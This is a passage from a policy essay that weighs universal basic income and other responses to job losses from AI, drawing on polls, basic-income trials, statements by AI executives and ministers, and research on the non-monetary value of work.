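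Employers value benefits because they help to recruit and keep staff. Critics object that benefits keep workers in jobs they would otherwise leave, an effect economists call job lock. In 1994 Brigitte Madrian compared married men who relied on their employer's health plan with others who had coverage from elsewhere. She estimated that relying on the plan cut the share who left voluntarily in a year from 16% to 12%. Employers can reply that training is more worthwhile when workers stay. Since 2014 insurers have had to accept customers with existing illnesses, which has probably weakened job lock, although the jump in marketplace insurance prices in 2026 may have strengthened it again.

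Critics also object that benefits give companies power over workers in a dispute. When about 48,000 General Motors workers went on strike in September 2019, the company stopped paying for their health insurance, then resumed after about a week of bad publicity. The union had a strike fund that could pay for coverage in the meantime. Most American workers have no union, and workers displaced by automation cannot regain their benefits by ending a strike.

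Even so, many people who dislike the system fear losing what they have. In a January 2019 KFF poll, 56% of Americans favored a national health plan that covered everyone. Support fell to 37% when the pollsters added that the plan would eliminate private insurance companies.

### AI executives who favor a basic income

Sam Altman of OpenAI was the best-known supporter of regular cash payments and helped pay for the trial in Texas and Illinois. Knight reports that in a May 2026 interview with The Atlantic, Altman said he no longer thought fixed payments alone would be enough. He now prefers a public wealth fund or "universal basic compute", which would give each person a share of computing capacity to use, sell or give away. A displaced clerk would have to sell most of that share to pay the rent, so its value to the clerk would depend on the price of computing.

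This change is smaller than it seems, because Sam Altman had already proposed an American Equity Fund in 2021. The fund would be financed by taxes on land and large companies, and after ten years it would pay each adult about $13,500 a year. That is $1,125 a month, close to the $1,000 that Andrew Yang proposed.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, expects work to become optional within 10 to 20 years and predicts a "universal high income". Rogelberg (2026), in *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*, notes that Musk has said little about how it would work. Any such payment would need a tax office to raise the money and an agency to send it. In 2025 Musk led the federal cost-cutting effort that shrank the staff of the Internal Revenue Service and the Social Security Administration.

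Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is more cautious than either of them. In an essay published with Anthropic's framework on job losses, he calls lasting displacement "undesirable and dangerous" and would first try to prevent it with wage insurance, retention credits and training grants. He would turn to a UBI only if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor. He also thinks that meaning and purpose ultimately matter more than income, but that policy can do little to help people find them except buy time.

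All three lead companies that would profit from automation, and a promise of future payments may make layoffs easier to accept. They are also unpopular advocates. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. President Trump has nevertheless taken up the theme. Huamani's *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (2026) reports that he said in June that AI companies should be "giving back something to the public", and that Altman had recently met Sanders to discuss a public stake in the industry.

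### Ministers in Britain and Germany

In January 2026 Jason Stockwood, Britain's investment minister and a former technology investor, told the Financial Times that the country would need "some sort of UBI" together with lifelong learning. According to Rogelberg's account of the interview, Stockwood was referring to workers in industries that AI might wipe out. A payment limited to them would not be universal, and officials would have to decide which industries counted. Stockwood had earlier suggested taxing technology companies to pay for UBI, but his remarks did not commit the government.

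German ministers have also become more open to the idea, according to *AI, the Future of Work* (Mureithi, 2026), a Basic Income Earth Network article that draws on a report by the broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Chancellor Friedrich Merz acknowledged that basic income deserved serious consideration, and Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, suggested that it could cushion the disruption. Merz's remark is not a policy commitment, and his coalition has meanwhile been toughening the penalties for unemployed people who turn down jobs or miss appointments.

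The German forecast that prompted the debate is also a weak argument for a UBI. Andrea Nahles, who heads the federal employment agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and a similar number of new ones to appear. If she is right, most Germans who lose their jobs to AI will need help changing occupations. Mureithi would introduce a basic income anyway, to share the gains from AI rather than to compensate the people it harms. Kirsten Herrmann of Mein Grundeinkommen, the charity behind the German trial, argues that people should have the security of a basic income before a crisis starts. Her point has some force, since a government can rarely build a new payment system during a crisis.

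### Objections from the right

Conservatives most often object to the cost of a universal basic income, which would be about a tenth of GDP before any of it was recovered in tax. They also argue that unconditional money makes people dependent on the state. Michael Strain makes a version of this argument when he worries about a long decline in employment.

Supporters reply that the trials found fairly small reductions in work. Strain's fear is harder to dismiss, because the trials lasted only a few years and nobody has good evidence on that point. But the wage top-up he prefers pays nothing to someone who can't find a job.

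Some on the right support a UBI as a replacement for existing programs. Milton Friedman wanted a negative income tax to replace much of the welfare system, and the political scientist Charles Murray proposed in 2006 to abolish all transfer programs, including Social Security, and give each adult $10,000 a year. Most supporters on the left want the payment in addition to existing programs. Supporters of a basic income can therefore disagree about whether it should leave poor families better or worse off.

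President Nixon's Family Assistance Plan, the closest the United States has come to a national guaranteed income, would have paid a family of four with no income $1,600 a year. It passed the House in 1970 but failed in the Senate, partly because conservatives thought it too generous and some liberals, backed by welfare-rights groups, thought it not generous enough.

### Objections from the left

Left-wing critics argue that a UBI leaves the owners of technology in control. In *Beyond Redistribution*, an essay for the LPE Project, a network of law and political economy scholars, Liu accepts that payments would reduce inequality and help displaced workers. But Liu objects that the case for them assumes automation is inevitable, when managers choose it. Amazon's managers decide which warehouse tasks to automate, and retailers adopted self-checkout to shift work onto customers. If the state compensates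 those who lose out afterwards, workers can only ask for a larger share of the proceeds and have no say in the decision to automate.

Liu adds that firms might automate more aggressively if they knew the state would support the workers they dismissed. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, unemployment insurance has this effect but a UBI does not. Liu may still be right about the politics, which the model leaves out, because voters who feel protected may resist layoffs less.

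Liu would give workers more power over technology through unions, employee ownership and industry-wide bargaining, and would steer public investment towards tools that help workers. These measures would work best before the jobs disappear. The longshoremen gave up their work rules in exchange for an income while they could still shut down the ports. But their deal left out later hires, and stronger unions would likewise do little for people no firm has employed. A UBI would not prevent workers from bargaining over technology, so the two conflict only if politicians use one as an excuse to avoid the other.

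### Votes, bans and cancelled trials

Voters have usually rejected a basic income in referendums. In June 2016, 76.9% of Swiss voters turned down a constitutional amendment to introduce one. The text set no amount, but campaigners suggested 2,500 francs a month for each adult. In October 2025, about 63% of Hamburg voters rejected a far more modest proposal, a three-year trial with about 2,000 residents. A majority approved stricter climate targets the same day, so Hamburg's voters were not simply rejecting every costly proposal.

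Trials are also vulnerable to a change of government. Before winning Ontario's 2018 election, the Progressive Conservatives said they would let the province's basic income pilot finish. They cancelled it within weeks of taking office, after it had enrolled 4,000 people. Payments stopped in March 2019, and the province dropped the follow-up research, so it spent much of the money without learning what the payments had done.

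In the United States, the main opposition has come from Republican state legislatures. Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota passed laws in 2023 and 2024 that stop cities and counties from running guaranteed-income programs. The Texas attorney general sued Harris County over a plan to pay about 1,900 poor households $500 a month, arguing that the state constitution forbids gifts of public money. The state supreme court blocked the payments in 2024. Paul Bettencourt, a Republican state senator, had called the plan "lottery socialism" because the county chose recipients at random.

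These bans apply to local governments and generally to payments without a work or training requirement. They would not stop Congress from creating a UBI, and wage insurance would probably be legal everywhere. Some local programs have become permanent. Cook County, which includes Chicago, put $7.5 million into its 2026 budget, enough to pay 1,250 people $500 a month for a year.

### The countries that have come closest

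No country pays all its residents enough to live on. The Marshall Islands probably comes closest to a national UBI in form. Since November 2025 it has offered every resident citizen about $200 a quarter, paid from a trust fund that the United States helped to create. Mongolia paid all its citizens around $15 a month from mining revenue, but the fund's commitments exceeded that revenue, and the payments ended in 2012. Iran's payments were much larger relative to income until inflation reduced their value.

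South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, has long supported basic income. In 2026 his government began paying everyone in a group of rural counties 150,000 won (about $100) a month for two years, in vouchers that must be spent locally. The program is mainly meant to sustain shrinking villages rather than to support displaced workers. All these payments except South Korea's are funded, like Alaska's dividend, by natural resources or a trust fund. No country has yet used its own taxpayers' money to fund a permanent payment to everyone.

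### What the polls depend on

Support for a UBI in American polls ranges from about one in six people to well over half, depending on the question. Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests messages for Democrats, reported the low figure in *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026). Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) let people choose as many policies as they liked, and Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, asked about taxing AI companies for several purposes. Gallup and NPR/Marist did older polling, and the Washington Examiner covered the NPR/Marist poll in *Just 26% of American voters support a universal basic income*.

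| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2018 | A UBI for workers who lose jobs because of AI, with no amount given | 48% for, 52% against |
| NPR/Marist, 2019 | $1,000 a month for every American adult | 26% for |
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | Whether the government should ensure that new jobs exist, give people money directly or do neither | 54% jobs, 17% money, 15% neither |
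| Verasight, June 2026 | Any of seven policies, including an AI tax that funds a dividend for all | 39.9% ticked the dividend |
| Data for Progress | A tax on AI companies to fund a UBI | 59% for |

Poll wording seems to affect support, which is higher when AI companies pay, lower when the question names a sum, and lowest when people have to choose between money and jobs. Gallup asked about a payment to displaced workers only, which isn't a UBI. Of those who supported it, 46%, or about 22% of all Americans, were willing to pay higher taxes for it themselves.

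Voters prefer jobs to payments in nearly every polling format. The same tax on AI companies won 74% support in the Data for Progress poll when the money went to creating jobs. In the Blue Rose poll, even Kamala Harris voters preferred jobs, by 57% to 21%. Blue Rose surveyed 12,000 people in December 2025 about a world in which machines did almost all paid work. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that most still preferred a jobs guarantee to a UBI, although consistent Democratic voters leaned towards the UBI. In the same survey, 67% said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

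CSAIP, a group that works on sharing the gains from AI, ran a tougher test of support in *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026). People read short arguments for and against each of 79 policies and then chose a side, with no "don't know" option. Supporters still outnumbered opponents for 61 of the 79, and help with finding and training for work did better than income support, new taxes or public ownership. Each argument was only one sentence long, so this support may not hold up against the much stronger arguments of an election campaign.

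Public ownership can be popular too. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 69% of people surveyed supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public wealth fund. These opinions are probably weakly held, since few people have thought about what the policy would involve. Poll answers can also be inconsistent. In the Blue Rose poll, 56% worried that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year, but only 52% worried about a job loss for any reason in that time, even though anyone with the first worry should also have the second.

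British opinion is more favorable. In YouGov's *What do Britons think of universal basic income in 2024* (2024), supporters led opponents by 13 points, down from 20 points two years earlier. Only 21% of Conservative voters were in favor. Supporters split almost evenly over whether the payment should cover all basic living costs or only some. In a July 2025 poll by the Greater London Authority (2025), 41% of Londoners who supported a UBI called it a high priority. Many of the other supporters might therefore not vote for it if it competed with hospitals or police for funding.

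### Do universal programs last longer?

Supporters of a UBI argue that programs for everyone survive because everyone defends them, while programs for the poor lose their funding. In 1998 the Swedish sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme found that rich countries that targeted benefits most tightly at the poor reduced inequality least, because voters there accepted smaller budgets. Later studies with newer data and more countries found a much weaker link, or none.

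The evidence from individual cases is mixed. In 1996 Congress replaced cash welfare for poor families with a fixed grant to the states. The grant is still $16.5 billion a year, so inflation has roughly halved its value. When Britain limited its winter fuel payment to the poorest pensioners in 2024, the number of recipients fell from about 11 million to 1.5 million. Within a year, the government restored the payment to most of those who had lost it, after a revolt that a smaller group probably could not have started. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which reached few workers, expired with little protest.

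Alaska's yearly oil fund dividend is the best test of a universal cash payment, and there broad support seems to have protected the payment's existence better than its size. In 1999, 83% of voters in an advisory ballot opposed spending the fund's earnings on government, and every governor since has kept the dividend. But in 2016 the governor cut it by half to help close a budget gap, and lawmakers have ignored the legal formula for setting it ever since. In 2025 each resident received $1,000, compared with about $3,800 under the formula.

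Voters also care about whether recipients seem to have earned the money. The earned income tax credit goes only to low-income workers, and it has grown for decades. Social Security is nearly universal, but retirees believe they paid for it. A UBI could not rely on this kind of support, because it would also go to people who have never worked. A program for displaced workers could, but there may be too few of them at any one time to defend it.

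### Does a state payment take away leverage?

Workers can strike, as the West Coast longshoremen did in 1971 to win back their guaranteed wage. But people who live on a UBI have no work to withhold, so they would depend on the goodwill of those who pay for it. The economist Ioana Marinescu told Rogelberg she worries that the winners from AI will later ask, "why do we have to pay for all these people's problems?"

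Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), extend this argument to governments. States have an incentive to look after their citizens partly because they need citizens' taxes and labor. If most revenue came from AI companies, a government would lose less by neglecting its citizens.

The Gulf states, where oil has long funded government, offer a partial precedent. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a review of earlier research written by Google DeepMind staff, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) report that most of these states employed over 60% of their working citizens in 2001, generally in secure, well-paid jobs. After oil prices crashed in the 2010s, governments cut subsidies on necessities and often repressed public protest. Chan and colleagues draw a parallel with marriage, where women with their own income are more likely to leave if they are unhappy but not if they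 are satisfied.

Supporters of a UBI have two good replies to the worry that people without paid work will lose political power. First, a UBI gives more leverage to people who still have jobs, because they can afford to refuse bad terms and don't depend on an employer for health insurance. Second, retired people also do no paid work, yet politicians in democracies fear them because they vote in large numbers. Citizens of the Gulf monarchies have no comparable vote. The danger is therefore greatest where elections are weak, or where the few people who pay the taxes also have most of the political influence.

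An ownership stake might be safer than a yearly payment, because courts protect private property better than they protect government spending. This protection would cover shares in a person's own name but not a public fund that lawmakers control, as Alaskans have found. The timing may matter more than the form, because workers who want lasting guarantees have more bargaining power while employers still need them.

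### What work gives besides pay

Another objection is that no payment can replace what people get from work. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that, besides income, a job provides a structure for the day, social contact, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. Others thought unemployment was harmful mainly because people lost income. When researchers tested both ideas on unemployed Australians, money worries were the best predictor of distress, but status, time structure and purpose also mattered.

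Losing a job can do severe harm even where benefits are generous. Chan and colleagues cite research on Danish plant closures that found displaced workers' risk of death was 79% higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11% higher 20 years later. Many people also keep working when they don't need the money. In Swedish and American studies, 85% to 89% of lottery winners stayed in work, although many took unpaid leave or cut their hours.

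More than 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives, and about 70% go through retirement with little change in well-being. But the 20 to 30% who feel forced to retire suffer much as unemployed people do. Social expectations also matter. In Germany, unemployed people became noticeably happier when they reached retirement age and were no longer expected to have a job, although their income and daily routine hardly changed.

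Chan and colleagues conclude that payments such as a UBI are "valuable but highly insufficient". The evidence that they are valuable is stronger than that phrase suggests. After plant closures, depression rose almost four times as much among Americans as among Europeans, who have better safety nets and different attitudes to work. Savings protected people in the United States, and suicide risk rose less in states with more generous unemployment benefits. Chan and colleagues chose which studies to include and left out the basic income trials, so their review cannot show how displaced workers would fare with a UBI. The German basic income trial improved mental health for years, but nearly all its participants had jobs.

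Whether people chose to stop working seems to be one of the main differences between those who do well without work and those who don't. A UBI would let some people leave a job they dislike, but it would not make a layoff voluntary. Employers can make job cuts more voluntary by offering money to anyone willing to leave, as the West Coast dock employers did with their early-retirement payments. This gives people who want to stay a better chance of keeping their jobs.

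The stigma of unemployment also depends on how many other people are out of work. British research found that losing a job hurt people less when their partner or many others in their region were also unemployed. If AI displaced only some occupations, as in the scenarios for 2030, the norm that adults should work would probably survive, and displaced workers would face the full stigma of not working. If most people stopped working, the norm might fade, though perhaps too slowly to help those who lost their jobs first.

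Ramamurti sees the polls as a reason to develop a practical jobs guarantee. The precedents are encouraging but narrow. Men who joined the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young Americans on environmental projects during the Great Depression, lived about a year longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives. Public employees in Arab countries also report being happier than private-sector employees, but their jobs have traditionally offered better pay and lighter work. Many young people in the Gulf stay unemployed waiting for these jobs, so an overly attractive guaranteed job could draw people away from work that is still needed.

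A replacement for work may not need to be full-time. Some studies of older adults found benefits from as little as an hour or two of volunteering a week, and little further gain from more. However, retired volunteers have usually finished a career, and a 24-year-old who has never had one may need more than two hours a week to feel useful.
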